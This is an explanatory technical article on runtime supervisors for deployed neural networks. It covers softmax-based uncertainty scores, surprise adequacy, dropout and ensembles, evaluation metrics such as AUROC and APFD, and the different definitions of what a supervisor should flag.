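# Uncertainty scores as runtime supervisors for deployed neural networks

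## What a runtime supervisor does

A runtime supervisor is software that runs alongside a neural network in a working system and decides, for each input, whether the rest of the system may use the network's output. Neural networks are programs that learn their behaviour from examples rather than following hand-written rules. They can read road signs from a car's camera or find a runway in a picture taken during landing, but they make mistakes, and nobody can test them on every input they will receive. The supervisor computes a numerical score that should be high when the output is likely to be wrong. If the score is too high, the system discards the output and does something safer. Researchers also call supervisors monitors, safety monitors or misbehaviour predictors.

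A classifier needs a runtime supervisor because it normally has no way to answer "none of these". It sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. Its last layer, usually a softmax layer, gives each class a number between 0 and 1. The numbers add up to 1, and the class with the largest number is the output. A traffic-sign classifier will therefore return a traffic sign even for a photograph of a sofa, possibly with a large number. *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring* (Weiss and Tonella, 2021) points out that a person can say "I do not know" in such cases, and gives the example of a self-driving car that hit an overturned truck, probably because its training data held too few overturned trucks.

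### From input to fallback

Write x for the input, u(x) for its score and t for the threshold, a number that the developers fix before deployment. The loop then goes like this:

1. The input x arrives and the network computes its output.
2. The supervisor computes u(x).
3. The supervisor compares u(x) with t.
4. If u(x) is below t, the system uses the output. If u(x) is equal to t or above it, the supervisor raises an alarm and the system runs its fallback, such as stopping at the side of the road or passing the picture to a person.

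(Some scores depend only on the input, so the supervisor can compute them before the network has run at all, and an alarm then saves the cost of running it.)

In a hypothetical example, a car's camera captures a speed-limit sign half covered in snow. The classifier gives 0.46 to "limit 80", 0.41 to "limit 60" and the remaining 0.13 to all the other signs combined, so it outputs "limit 80". The supervisor uses one of the simplest scores, one minus the largest softmax value, and gets 0.54. This is above the threshold t, which the developers have set at 0.30, so the supervisor raises an alarm, and the car ignores the reading and keeps to the limit already in force.

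Whether the supervisor was right to raise the alarm depends on what is under the snow, which it cannot check. If the sign reads 60, the alarm kept the car from acting on a wrong limit and counts as a correct alarm. If the sign reads 80, the network was right and the alarm was a false alarm. Without the snow, the network puts 0.97 on the right class, the score drops to 0.03, and the supervisor lets the output through, which is a correct acceptance. If the network puts 0.97 on the wrong class for another sign, the score is again 0.03 and the car acts on the wrong limit, which is a miss. Moving the threshold t does not help much, because any t low enough to catch this sign would also reject the clean one.

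Weiss and Tonella require only that a classifier's score rise with the likelihood that the output is wrong. For a network that outputs a quantity, such as a steering angle, the score should rise with the size of the error. The scores only need to rank inputs that the network gets wrong above inputs it gets right. A score of 0.54 need not mean a 54% chance of error, and doubling every score along with the threshold would change no decision. Developers could therefore take scores first devised for ranking test inputs and try them on live ones.

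### Counting the outcomes

The usual metrics all come from counting the four outcomes. Suppose a supervised classifier processes 1,000 sign images and gets 100 of them wrong (these counts are invented too):

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network output wrong | 80 correct alarms | 20 misses | 100 |
| Network output right | 90 false alarms | 810 correct acceptances | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

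A "positive" is an input that the supervisor should reject. The true positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that raise an alarm, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of correct outputs that raise an alarm, here 90 of 900, or 10%. Precision is the share of alarms that were justified, here 80 of 170, or 47%. The acceptance rate is 83%. Of the 830 accepted outputs, 810 are correct, so accuracy is nearly 98% among accepted outputs, compared with 90% among all outputs.

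Unlike the two rates, precision depends on how often the network fails. If the same supervisor, which flags 80% of wrong predictions and 10% of correct ones, monitors a better network that gets only 10 images in 1,000 wrong, it raises 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones. Precision falls to about 7%, even though the supervisor's two rates haven't changed.

All of these numbers are calculated at a single threshold. Researchers compare scores without choosing a threshold by varying t across its whole range and plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The plot is called the ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve. The area under it, AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose two wrong outputs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three right ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong output scores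 higher in five of the six possible pairs of one wrong and one right output, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a score that ranks every wrong output above every right one gives 1.

A supervisor can have a high AUROC and still be a poor choice, because AUROC includes thresholds that no developer would choose and ignores how rare failures are. When failures are much rarer than successes, Weiss and Tonella prefer a measure based on precision, as do Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) in their survey of the field, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*. Weiss and Tonella also argue for judging the network and supervisor together, by the accuracy on accepted inputs and the acceptance rate. Either figure alone is easy to improve at the other's expense. For example, accepting only the ten easiest images of the day would give very high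 accuracy but a low acceptance rate.

In their own traffic-sign experiment, the classifier was right on 81% of the test images. The supervisor used the simple softmax score, with a threshold meant to reject about 10% of the images that the classifier gets right. It accepted 75% of images, and the classifier was right on 97% of those. These rounded figures imply that, out of every 100 images, the supervisor rejected about 17 of the 19 errors, let about 2 through, and rejected about 8 images that the classifier had read correctly. This is a good result for a score that takes almost no computation, although a classifier that gets a fifth of its images wrong also gives a supervisor many errors to catch.

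Failures are harder to count outside classification. A network that predicts steering angles is always off by some amount, so somebody has to decide how large an error counts as a failure, as Ferreira and colleagues note. Many errors also have no consequences. Mistaking a tree for a street lamp may not change what the car does, whereas overlooking a pedestrian may kill someone. For driving systems, researchers therefore often count misbehaviours of the whole car, such as leaving the road, and they count an alarm as correct only if it comes early enough to be useful.

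### Two kinds of uncertainty

Weiss and Tonella separate two causes of a network's errors and illustrate both with handwritten digits. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the input itself. One of their images shows a figure that could be a 1 or a 4, and neither a perfect network nor a person could determine which the writer meant. Epistemic uncertainty comes from shortcomings in the model or its training. Another image shows a 4 written as a Roman numeral, which is unambiguous to a reader who knows Roman numerals, but a network whose training data held none has no basis for getting it right. An ordinary digit on an unfamiliar background can also cause epistemic uncertainty.

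More data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty, although the textbook account is that it removes epistemic uncertainty and leaves aleatoric uncertainty unchanged. Another million Arabic digits would not help the network recognize Roman numerals, though a few labelled Roman numerals might. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves the point using two types of input, A and B. Every type-B input has the same label, set by one hidden coin flip, J. The labels of type-A inputs are separate coin flips, independent of J, and all the training data are of type A. The uncertainty about a type-B label is then exactly one bit, and all of it comes from not knowing J. The field's standard measure of epistemic uncertainty is the mutual information between the hidden variable and the label, meaning how much knowing one would tell you about the other. By that measure,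 the whole bit is epistemic, but no amount of type-A data reduces it, while a single labelled type-B example removes it.

Young concludes that epistemic uncertainty needs to be split into two parts, one that more of the same data can reduce and one that only data from somewhere else can reduce. If Roman numerals trigger a supervisor's alarms, collecting more of the usual digits and retraining will not stop the alarms.

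Attempts to measure the two kinds separately have also gone poorly. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) tested two methods of separating them and found that neither succeeds. A position paper, *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025), reports that estimates of aleatoric uncertainty detect unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic estimates do, and that epistemic estimates predict disagreement among human labellers about as well as aleatoric ones do. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) think the two words have too many meanings, including how unsure a model is, how much more data would help, and how accurate the model is.

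This matters little for a supervisor that only accepts or rejects, since it should reject both the ambiguous 1-or-4 and the Roman numeral. The distinction matters more after rejection, because a person can read a Roman numeral but cannot resolve a real ambiguity. A more worrying problem for supervision, which Bickford Smith and colleagues also point out, is that a model's uncertainty describes the model's own beliefs, which may not match reality. Developers therefore have to test, for each network and each kind of input, whether high scores go with wrong outputs.

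### Nominal and out-of-distribution conditions

Nominal conditions are operating conditions like those in the training and validation data. An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the training data, such as a foggy image when the training images were all sunny, or an object that belongs to none of the known classes. Networks do not always get out-of-distribution inputs wrong, and they also make errors under nominal conditions.

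Weiss and Tonella tested their supervisors on ordinary test images and on artificially corrupted ones, with thresholds set on nominal data only. Corruption made little difference for traffic signs, where accuracy on accepted images stayed at 97% and the acceptance rate fell from 75% to 70%. On handwritten digits, the network's own accuracy fell from 96% on clean images to 74% on corrupted ones. The softmax supervisor raised accuracy on the corrupted digits back to 96%, but accepted only 48% of them. Those figures imply that it rejected well over a third of the corrupted digits that the network had read correctly, although its threshold was meant to reject about a tenth. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the same score raised accuracy under corruption from 50% to 75%, so a quarter of the accepted outputs were still wrong.

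A false positive rate measured on nominal data is therefore reliable only for nominal data, yet supervisors matter most when conditions change. In these experiments the supervisor still helped, because the outputs it accepted were correct more often than the network's outputs overall. But the developers could no longer predict how many false alarms it would raise or how many errors would remain.

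### Where supervisors are in use

Monitoring is routine for machine learning in commercial use, but most of it differs from runtime supervision. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 academic and industry sources. The commercial and open-source tools it describes mainly track the health of a service over time, for example whether accuracy is slipping or this month's inputs have drifted away from the training data. These tools alert an engineer, but they do not usually check each output before another system acts on it.

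Even this broader field has little evidence from real operations. Naveed and colleagues class 53% of their sources as laboratory validation, 24% as proposals with no real evaluation, and 13% as evaluations in an industrial setting. Their tables list eight sources that use uncertainty-based techniques, the family that includes the softmax score, and none of the eight is among the industrial evaluations. The review excludes large language models and papers that only present a new detector for out-of-distribution inputs, so it misses a good deal of relevant research. However, the detector papers probably don't report many deployments.

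In their survey, Ferreira and colleagues describe supervisors for safety-critical uses, including self-driving cars, drones choosing an emergency landing spot and taxiing aircraft. Most of the system-level tests they cite were run in simulation. In the taxiing study, the monitors prevented every runway exit in the experimental data. They still consider certification an open problem because there is no settled way to determine how a perception error affects the safety of the whole system.

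Supervisors can also save money by reducing calls to a large remote network. This use is less demanding because a false alarm causes only one extra call. *Adopting Two Supervisors for Efficient Use of Large-Scale Remote Deep Neural Networks* (Weiss and Tonella, 2023) describes a prototype in which a small network on the user's device handles the easy inputs and a supervisor sends the hard ones to the remote network. A second supervisor then checks the remote network's output. In four case studies, the prototype could halve the number of remote calls with almost no loss of accuracy.

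Monitoring led to more needless rejections in an aircraft system than in the traffic-sign system. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) added three monitors to a network that finds runways in images taken during landing. The network made an error on about 20% of 2,212 synthetic test images. Together the monitors caught roughly half of those errors, but they also rejected images that the network had handled correctly, amounting to 31% of the full test set. Fewer than one rejection in four was justified. Two of the monitors check only operating conditions or image properties, so they reject unusual inputs whether or not the network can handle them. The third checks the network's internal values and is the most similar to the traffic-sign supervisor. By itself it raised false alarms on about 8% of the images that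 the network had handled correctly, a rate close to the traffic-sign supervisor's, but it caught only a fifth of the errors. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison. Dario and colleagues judge that their monitored system is not available often enough for safety-critical deployment.

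## Scores made for ranking tests and their use on live inputs

Many supervisor scores come from software testing, where researchers designed them to save labelling work. Unlabelled test inputs are usually cheap to collect, but someone has to label each one to check whether the network got it right. *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) points out that labelling ImageNet took more than 49,000 workers about nine years. Test prioritization ranks the unlabelled inputs so that people first label those likely to expose errors. If the budget covers only 500 labels, those 500 inputs should expose as many of the network's errors as possible.

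Byun, Sharma and colleagues (2019) suggested in one sentence of *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* that the scores used to rank test inputs might also be used in a running system to decide when to trigger a backup mechanism, but they did not test the idea. A score must meet stricter requirements to reject live inputs than to rank tests, and some prioritization methods cannot be used for rejection at all.

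### Scores from the softmax output

Four common scores use only a classifier's softmax output, p₁ to p_C for C classes. The largest and second-largest values are p_max and p_second.

- One minus the maximum softmax value is 1 − p_max. This is the score in the example of the snow-covered sign.
- The top-two score is 1 − (p_max − p_second). It is high when the runner-up class comes close to the winner. Papers call the gap itself the margin or the prediction-confidence score.
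- DeepGini is 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_C²).
- Entropy is −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_C log p_C).

DeepGini is the probability that two classes drawn independently at random, with the softmax values as probabilities, will differ. An output of (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.5, and (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.18. Feng and colleagues prove that DeepGini reaches its maximum only when all classes have the same value. They note that entropy also has this property, but prefer DeepGini because squares are simpler to compute than logarithms. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, add that one minus the largest softmax value has the property too.

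With three or more classes, the four scores can disagree about which input is more suspicious:

| Softmax output | One minus maximum | Top-two score | DeepGini | Entropy (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.95 |

DeepGini and entropy rank the second input as more uncertain because its remaining 0.4 of probability is spread more evenly. The top-two score ranks the first input as more uncertain because its runner-up class has a probability of 0.3 rather than 0.2. One minus the maximum is 0.4 for both inputs, so it ranks them equally.

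With two classes, the scores no longer disagree about the order of inputs. Let m be the larger softmax value, so the smaller is 1 − m. One minus the maximum is then 1 − m, the top-two score is 2(1 − m), DeepGini is 2m(1 − m), and entropy is −m log m − (1 − m) log(1 − m). All four fall as m rises from 0.5 to 1, so they rank inputs identically. When Weiss and Tonella ranked film reviews that a network had classified as positive or negative, the results for the four scores matched to the last printed digit.

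A supervisor for a two-class network can therefore use any of these scores, as long as its threshold fits the score. To reject every input with m at or below 0.9, it needs a threshold of 0.10 for one minus the maximum, 0.20 for the top-two score, 0.18 for DeepGini and about 0.33 for entropy. Thresholds also don't carry over between networks with different numbers of classes, because the range of a score can change. DeepGini's maximum, for example, is 0.5 with two classes and 0.9 with ten.

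These scores take almost no extra computation once the network has run. They apply only to classifiers and need the full list of softmax values, which a remote service that returns only the winning class would not provide. *TopoMap* (2025) counts even that list as internal access.

### Surprise adequacy

Surprise adequacy, introduced by Kim and colleagues in 2018, is a family of scores that compare a network's neuron activations on a new input with those on the training data. The developer picks a layer and records the values of its neurons for every training input. These values are called the activation trace, written a(x) for an input x. A new input gets a high score if its trace is unlike the recorded ones.

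Distance-based surprise starts by finding the training input t₁ whose trace is closest to a(x), among those to which the network gives the same class as x. Next it finds the training input t₂ whose trace is closest to that of t₁, among those with any other predicted class. The score is a ratio of two distances:

DSA(x) = ‖a(x) − a(t₁)‖ / ‖a(t₁) − a(t₂)‖

If the new trace lies 2 units from t₁, and t₁ lies 8 units from t₂, the score is 0.25. A new trace 6 units from the same t₁ would score 0.75. This version works only for classifiers because it needs classes.

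Likelihood-based surprise estimates how densely the training traces fill the region around the new trace, a(x). It centres a small bell curve on every training trace and adds the curves to get a density f. The score is −log f(a(x)), which is high where training traces are sparse.

Mahalanobis surprise replaces those bell curves with the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the training traces. Σ records how much each neuron varies and how the neurons vary together. The score is the square root of (a(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a(x) − μ). In effect, it measures distance from the mean in units of normal variation, so a deviation of 5 counts for much more in a neuron that normally varies by 1 than in one that normally varies by 10. For classifiers, researchers often fit the likelihood and Mahalanobis versions separately for each predicted class.

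The distance version is slow because it compares each new trace with every stored one. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) rewrote the original code in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*. On a desktop computer, their version scored the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, in 4 seconds instead of 132. Keeping only a random third of the training traces reduced the distance score's ability to detect adversarial images (images altered slightly to make the network misclassify them) by less than 1%.

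Besides speed, the reported weaknesses include sensitivity to the choice of layer and to retraining. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, reading a different layer of the same network could lower the AUROC for detecting altered inputs from 0.99 to 0.82. When Weiss and colleagues trained the same architecture 100 times, the likelihood version's AUROC on adversarial digits ranged from 0.88 to 0.96, while the distance version's varied by only about 0.02. A developer who retrains a network would therefore have to test the score again, even if nothing else has changed. These AUROC figures describe how well the score separates altered images from unaltered ones, whether or not the network got them wrong. Detecting the network's errors is a different task, and *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) measures the two separately.

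### Repeated predictions and reconstruction error

Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step, and developers normally disable it once training ends. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the same input through the network T times, which gives T slightly different outputs. For a classifier, the score can be the entropy of the average softmax output, or the share of runs that disagree with the most common class. If 150 of 200 runs predict "limit 80", that share is 0.25. The method also works for networks that output a quantity, such as a steering angle, where the score is the variance of the T outputs.

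A deep ensemble does something similar with M separate networks, which developers train independently on the same task. As *JUCAL* (2026) sets out, the classical version averages their softmax outputs:

p̄(y | x) = (1/M) · [p₁(y | x) + … + p_M(y | x)]

Any of the four softmax scores can then be computed from the average. If one network outputs (0.9, 0.1) and another outputs (0.1, 0.9), each has a DeepGini score of 0.18, but their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has the maximum score of 0.5.

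All these runs increase the total computation. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), which presents a software library for such methods, includes a comparison in which a single baseline network takes about 23 billion operations and the most computationally demanding method takes 372 billion, about sixteen times as many.

An autoencoder is a second network that compresses an input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from it. Developers train it on the same kind of data as the main network. It should rebuild unfamiliar images less accurately than familiar ones, so the score is the reconstruction error, usually the average squared difference between the pixels of the original and the copy. This calculation doesn't use the main network, so the score can be ready before that network's output, but it contains no information about which inputs the main network is likely to get wrong.

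| Score | What it needs | Work for each live input |
|---|---|---|
| Four softmax scores | Softmax output | Almost none |
| Distance surprise | One layer's activations and the stored training traces | Comparison with every stored trace |
| Likelihood surprise | The same | Density calculation over the stored traces |
| Mahalanobis surprise | One layer's activations, with a stored mean and covariance | One matrix calculation, whatever the size of the training set |
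| Monte Carlo dropout | A network with dropout layers | T runs, often 10 to 200 |
| Deep ensemble | M trained networks | M runs |
| Autoencoder error | The input and a second trained network | One run of the second network |

### Near a boundary or far from the training data

Some of the scores respond to inputs near a decision boundary, and others to inputs far from the training data. A decision boundary is the border between inputs that a network puts in different classes. The top-two score measures closeness to the boundary most directly, because the gap between the two classes shrinks to zero there. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the gap for this purpose. The other softmax scores also tend to be high near boundaries. Likelihood surprise, Mahalanobis surprise and reconstruction error measure distance from the training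 data.

Distance surprise increases both when an input is far from the training data, which raises the numerator, and when another class is close by, which lowers the denominator. Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles measure disagreement between predictions, which can arise both near a class boundary and far from the training data, where nothing in training forced the predictions to agree.

*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares two uncertainty scores on a problem whose classes are two interlocking crescents of points. The score for ambiguity between classes was high along the border but low for points far from both crescents, even where the network misclassified them. The score for distance from the training data was high for those distant points but low for errors along the border.

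Their own method, DuFP, combines an ambiguity score with an atypicality score. The ambiguity score is the estimated probability of the strongest competing class divided by that of the predicted class. The atypicality score is one divided by the density of training examples of the predicted class around the input. The best results came from a mixture weighted mostly toward ambiguity, with default weights of 0.8 on ambiguity and 0.2 on atypicality. On a 100-class image dataset, the weight on atypicality fell to 0.01.

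Li and colleagues put the maximum softmax value in the atypicality group, which seems doubtful. In their results, across 18 combinations of dataset and condition, the maximum softmax value and the top-two score never differed by more than 0.3 percentage points in how well they found errors. If the two measured different things, the gaps would probably be larger.

### How well the scores rank errors

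The usual measure of a ranking is the average percentage of faults detected, or APFD. Suppose a test set has n inputs, the network gets k of them wrong, and oᵢ is the place of the i-th wrong one in the ranking. Then

APFD = 1 − (o₁ + … + o_k)/(k·n) + 1/(2n)

With ten inputs and errors in first and third place, the APFD is 1 − 4/20 + 1/20, or 85%. A random order gives about 50%. A perfect order gives 1 − k/(2n), which is 90% here and not 100%, so the best possible APFD depends on how often the network fails. If r is the share of inputs it gets wrong, the formula becomes

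APFD = 1 − r/2 − (1 − r)(1 − AUROC)

For a given network and test set, a score with a higher APFD therefore also has a higher AUROC, and vice versa. Comparing APFD figures across datasets can be misleading.

Byun and colleagues used a variant that divides by the area for a perfect order. They compared softmax entropy, Monte Carlo dropout and distance surprise on four digit classifiers. All three scored between about 87 and 95 out of 100, and none was consistently best. They also tested two networks that estimate a taxiing aircraft's position relative to the runway's centre line, using images from a flight simulator. Only dropout could be used on these networks, and it scored from 75 to 86. The scores worked less well on the classifiers that made more errors. Softmax entropy scored 94.8 on the classifier with 96% test accuracy and 87.9 on the one with 73%. This is awkward for supervision,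 because a weak network needs a supervisor more.

The most thorough comparison is Weiss and Tonella's 2022 replication of the DeepGini study. They tested 39 prioritizers on four tasks and repeated the training 100 times to average out luck. Each task had an ordinary test set and a second one that added corrupted inputs. These are some of the MNIST results:

| Score | APFD, nominal | APFD, with corrupted images | Time to rank a test set |
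|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 98.22% | 87.80% | 1 s |
| One minus maximum | 98.22% | 88.09% | 1 s |
| Top-two score | 98.21% | 88.61% | 1 s |
| Entropy | 98.20% | 87.27% | 1 s |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 200 runs | 97.35% | 90.59% | 221 s |
| Distance surprise | 92.48% | 69.73% | 1,060 s |
| Mahalanobis surprise, per class | 89.86% | 68.64% | 60 s |
| Likelihood surprise, per class | 87.47% | 65.13% | 152 s |

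DeepGini beat every surprise score on all four tasks, which confirmed the original finding. But Weiss and Tonella found no statistically significant difference among the softmax scores, and DeepGini was no better than the simplest score, one minus the maximum softmax probability. Dropout did best on the corrupted digits but took more than 200 times as much computation. On the film reviews, it was clearly the worst of the uncertainty scores.

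On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, DeepGini's APFD was only 70.89%. Part of that drop comes from the measure itself, because the networks got about 31% of the photographs wrong, and with that many errors even a perfect ordering would score about 85%. By the formula above, DeepGini's AUROC was about 0.80 on CIFAR-10 and 0.99 on MNIST.

Weiss and Tonella also used a different kind of difficult input. Feng and colleagues had added adversarial images to their test sets, which Weiss and Tonella argue gave DeepGini an unfair advantage. Many attacks make the smallest change that flips the network's answer. This leaves the altered image just across the decision boundary, where the original class still scores nearly as high as the new one, so any softmax score can pick it out. Such attacks also act on the same output that DeepGini is calculated from. DeepGini's APFD on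 MNIST had been above 98% with adversarial images, but it was 87.80% with realistic corruptions such as noise and blur.

Other attacks have the opposite effect. Li and colleagues mixed ordinary images with adversarial ones from five attack methods, and DeepGini's APFD was between 49% and 52% on three of their four image datasets, no better than chance. This is probably because some attacks keep changing the image after the prediction has flipped, until the wrong class has a softmax value near 1. Results on adversarial inputs therefore depend heavily on the attack and are a poor guide to how well a score works in fog or with a dirty lens.

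Softmax scores still do well in recent comparisons. Li and colleagues compared 23 existing methods with DuFP and averaged each method's rank over 18 combinations of dataset and condition. The top-two score and entropy had an average rank of 5.8, and DeepGini 6.3. Newer methods designed specifically for the task ranged from 5.8 to 10.7. DuFP came first with 1.2, but on clean data it beat DeepGini by only 0.5 to 5 points of APFD. The surprise scores did badly in this study, mostly between 50% and 60%. However, Li and colleagues ranked inputs by surprise coverage rather than by the raw scores. Surprise coverage sorts the scores into buckets and favours inputs that fill new ones.

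Raw surprise looks better in the comparison by Liu and colleagues, who tested 14 pairs of dataset and network with the same kind of measure as Byun and colleagues. DeepGini and distance surprise both average 0.88, likelihood surprise 0.80 and dropout 0.71, against 0.56 for a random order. NCIP, Liu and colleagues' own method, averages 0.91. It measures how much a prediction changes across 30 versions of the network saved at different points in training, and adds the top-two score.

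A supervisor rejects the inputs at the top of the ranking, so that part may matter more than the average over the whole ranking. *MetaSel* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2025) tested this part directly by counting how many errors each method found within a budget of 1% to 10% of the inputs, as a share of the most it could have found. When the budget is smaller than the number of errors, this share equals the precision of a supervisor that rejects exactly the selected inputs. The networks had first been trained on one kind of image and then adapted to a corrupted version of it.

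The softmax scores did less well here. MetaSel came first or tied for first throughout. Among the other methods, a plain softmax score was the best in only 6 of 92 combinations of test set and budget, all of them on digits. Methods that train a second model to predict errors, or that use an input's nearest neighbours, usually did better. None of them was reliably the best, so a developer could not have known in advance which to choose.

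### From ranking to rejecting

A tester who can label 500 inputs picks the 500 with the highest scores, whatever the values of those scores. A supervisor receives one input at a time, so it compares each score with a fixed threshold instead of ranking the inputs.

A score can rank tests very well even if its values drift with the weather. If fog adds 0.2 to the score of every image, the ranking and the APFD stay the same. But a supervisor with a threshold of 0.30 now rejects every image that would have scored 0.10 or more in clear weather, which could be most of them.

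Even when the scores don't drift, a high APFD can also come with many false alarms. Suppose a set of 10,000 images has 100 errors, ranked at every fourth place from the 4th to the 400th. The APFD is 98%. To catch all the errors, the threshold must reject the top 400 images, and 300 of those alarms are false. A stricter threshold that catches only 50 errors still raises 150 false alarms. These false alarms barely lower the APFD because 300 correct images are a small part of 10,000.

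The real MNIST figures have the same problem. The networks in the 2022 replication got about 85 of the 10,000 ordinary test images wrong. An APFD of 98.22% means the average error ranks about 178th. A threshold that rejects every image down to that rank raises 178 alarms, of which at most 85 can be correct, so precision is at most 48%. For distance surprise, with an APFD of 92.48%, the average error ranks about 752nd, and precision at that threshold is at most 11%. The APFD values differ by less than six points, but a supervisor's users would notice the difference in false alarms.

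Nor can developers avoid the problem by reading the score as a probability and rejecting, say, anything with more than a 5% chance of error. Weiss and Tonella warn that one minus the maximum typically underestimates the chance of a fault, and that nobody should trust these scores blindly outside the uses they tested. Surprise scores have no natural scale at all, since their values depend on the layer and on the training data. (The same pair's 2021 experiments with supervised classifiers set thresholds from data instead.)

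Some prioritization methods do not work on live inputs because an input's priority depends on the other inputs in the set. The clearest example is the coverage-additional method, which testers first used for ordinary software. It first picks the test that runs the most parts of the program, then repeatedly picks the test that adds the most parts not yet run. In an example from Feng and colleagues, test A runs six of a program's eight statements, B runs five, and C and D run four each. B comes last because A has already run all five of its statements. Without A in the set, B would come first. For neural networks, researchers apply the same method to neurons or ranges of activation instead of statements. A live input is not part of such a set, and the network is no less likely to be wrong about it because an earlier input activated the same neurons.

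The simpler coverage-total method ranks each input by its own coverage, so in principle a supervisor could use it. But some kinds of coverage give every input the same score. One kind counts a neuron as covered if it is among the k most active in its layer, so every input covers the same number of neurons. Surprise coverage has a similar defect, because each input fills one bucket. A supervisor can use the raw surprise value instead, which also ranks tests better. On ordinary MNIST images, Weiss and Tonella got an APFD of 92% from raw distance surprise and about 65% from the coverage-additional version.

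Newer methods can depend on the rest of the set in less obvious ways. DuFP rescales both of its scores using the lowest and highest values in the whole test set. NCIP also standardizes its two components before adding them, and it needs 30 versions of the network for each input. Nearest-neighbour smoothing, described by Abbasishahkoo and colleagues, averages an input's softmax output with those of similar inputs in the test set. Developers could adapt all three by taking the ranges, averages or neighbours from a stored reference set. This would change the scores slightly, and the published rankings do not show how well the adapted scores work.

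Live use also limits the time available for scoring. Testers can leave a ranking to run overnight, but a car may have only a few hundredths of a second per camera frame. Distance surprise took 1,060 seconds on MNIST, or about a tenth of a second per image. The 2021 code took 4 seconds for 10,000 images, but that figure leaves out preparation and relies on scoring many images at once. A supervisor can do the preparation in advance, but it cannot wait for a batch to fill. Published ranking times can therefore overestimate or underestimate the scoring time in live use, which has to be measured on the actual device. Time is not a problem for softmax scores, which add almost nothing to the network's own running time.

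*SNAP-UQ* (2025) describes a surprise score built for live use on very small devices. Small add-on modules predict the activations of selected layers from earlier ones, and the score is the average squared prediction error, scaled by how much error each module expects. Computing the score takes one run of the network and no stored training traces. A logistic function converts the score to a value between 0 and 1, which the device can compare with a threshold. Developers fit this function on a small labelled set of examples, which must include corrupted or unfamiliar inputs as well as ordinary ones.

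## What the supervisor is asked to detect

Researchers use at least five definitions of an input that should raise an alarm, and a supervisor that does well under one definition can do badly under another.

- A wrong output differs from the true answer. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, call the set of inputs that a network gets right its model scope. The scope of a network f is {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, where Ω(x) is the true answer, and a perfect supervisor rejects everything outside it. The scope changes whenever developers retrain the network.
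- An unfamiliar input is an out-of-distribution one. Whether an input is unfamiliar depends on the training data and not on how well the network copes with it.
- An ambiguous input has more than one class that could be correct. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, define it as an input x whose true probability P(c | x) is above zero for more than one class c. This depends only on the task, not on the network.
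- An input outside the permitted operating conditions breaks a rule that the system's designers wrote in advance, such as "daylight only". Engineers call the permitted conditions the operational design domain.
- A coming failure of the whole system is a misbehaviour such as a car leaving the road. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, argue that roboticists should ask how competently the whole robot copes with unfamiliar conditions.

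A camera image taken in thick fog can fit all five descriptions, which is probably why people often treat them as the same thing.

### Four hard cases

Guérin and colleagues brightened photographs from CIFAR-10. A network that classified 94% of the originals correctly still got 80% right after moderate brightening. An alarm on one of these brightened photographs is correct if the supervisor is meant to detect unfamiliar inputs, but usually false if it is meant to detect wrong outputs. Surprise scores and autoencoder error should be high if the brightening takes the image far from the training data. Softmax-based uncertainty scores should stay low as long as one class has a much higher probability than the others.

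The network may give an ordinary photograph of a cat 0.99 for "dog". One minus the maximum is then only 0.01. The surprise scores can also be low, because the photograph resembles many training images and produces similar activations. In that case both kinds of score miss the error, and an ensemble catches it only if some of its other networks disagree.

For the handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 4, softmax-based uncertainty scores should be high if the network has learned to split the probability between the two classes. Surprise scores should be low if the training data contained similar digits. If each reading is correct half the time, a supervisor that rejects all such digits will be wrong to do so in about half of the cases, and a better score could not prevent these false alarms.

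A wrong steering angle may do no harm at all. Suppose a network turns the wheel slightly too far for one camera frame on a wide, straight road. The car drifts a few centimetres and the next output corrects it. The same error on a narrow bend could put the car in a ditch. Monte Carlo dropout could give the same variance in both places. The harm depends on the car's speed, the width of the lane and the outputs that follow, none of which enters the score directly. (The opposite also happens: many small errors to the same side can add up to a crash, although no single one looks alarming.)

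| Case | Softmax scores | Surprise scores and autoencoder error | Dropout and ensembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar image, classified correctly | Should accept | Should raise an alarm | Should accept if the predictions agree |
| Familiar image, misclassified with high confidence | Should miss it | Should miss it | Should catch it only if the predictions disagree |
| Digit with two valid readings | Should catch it | Should miss it | Depends on the formula |
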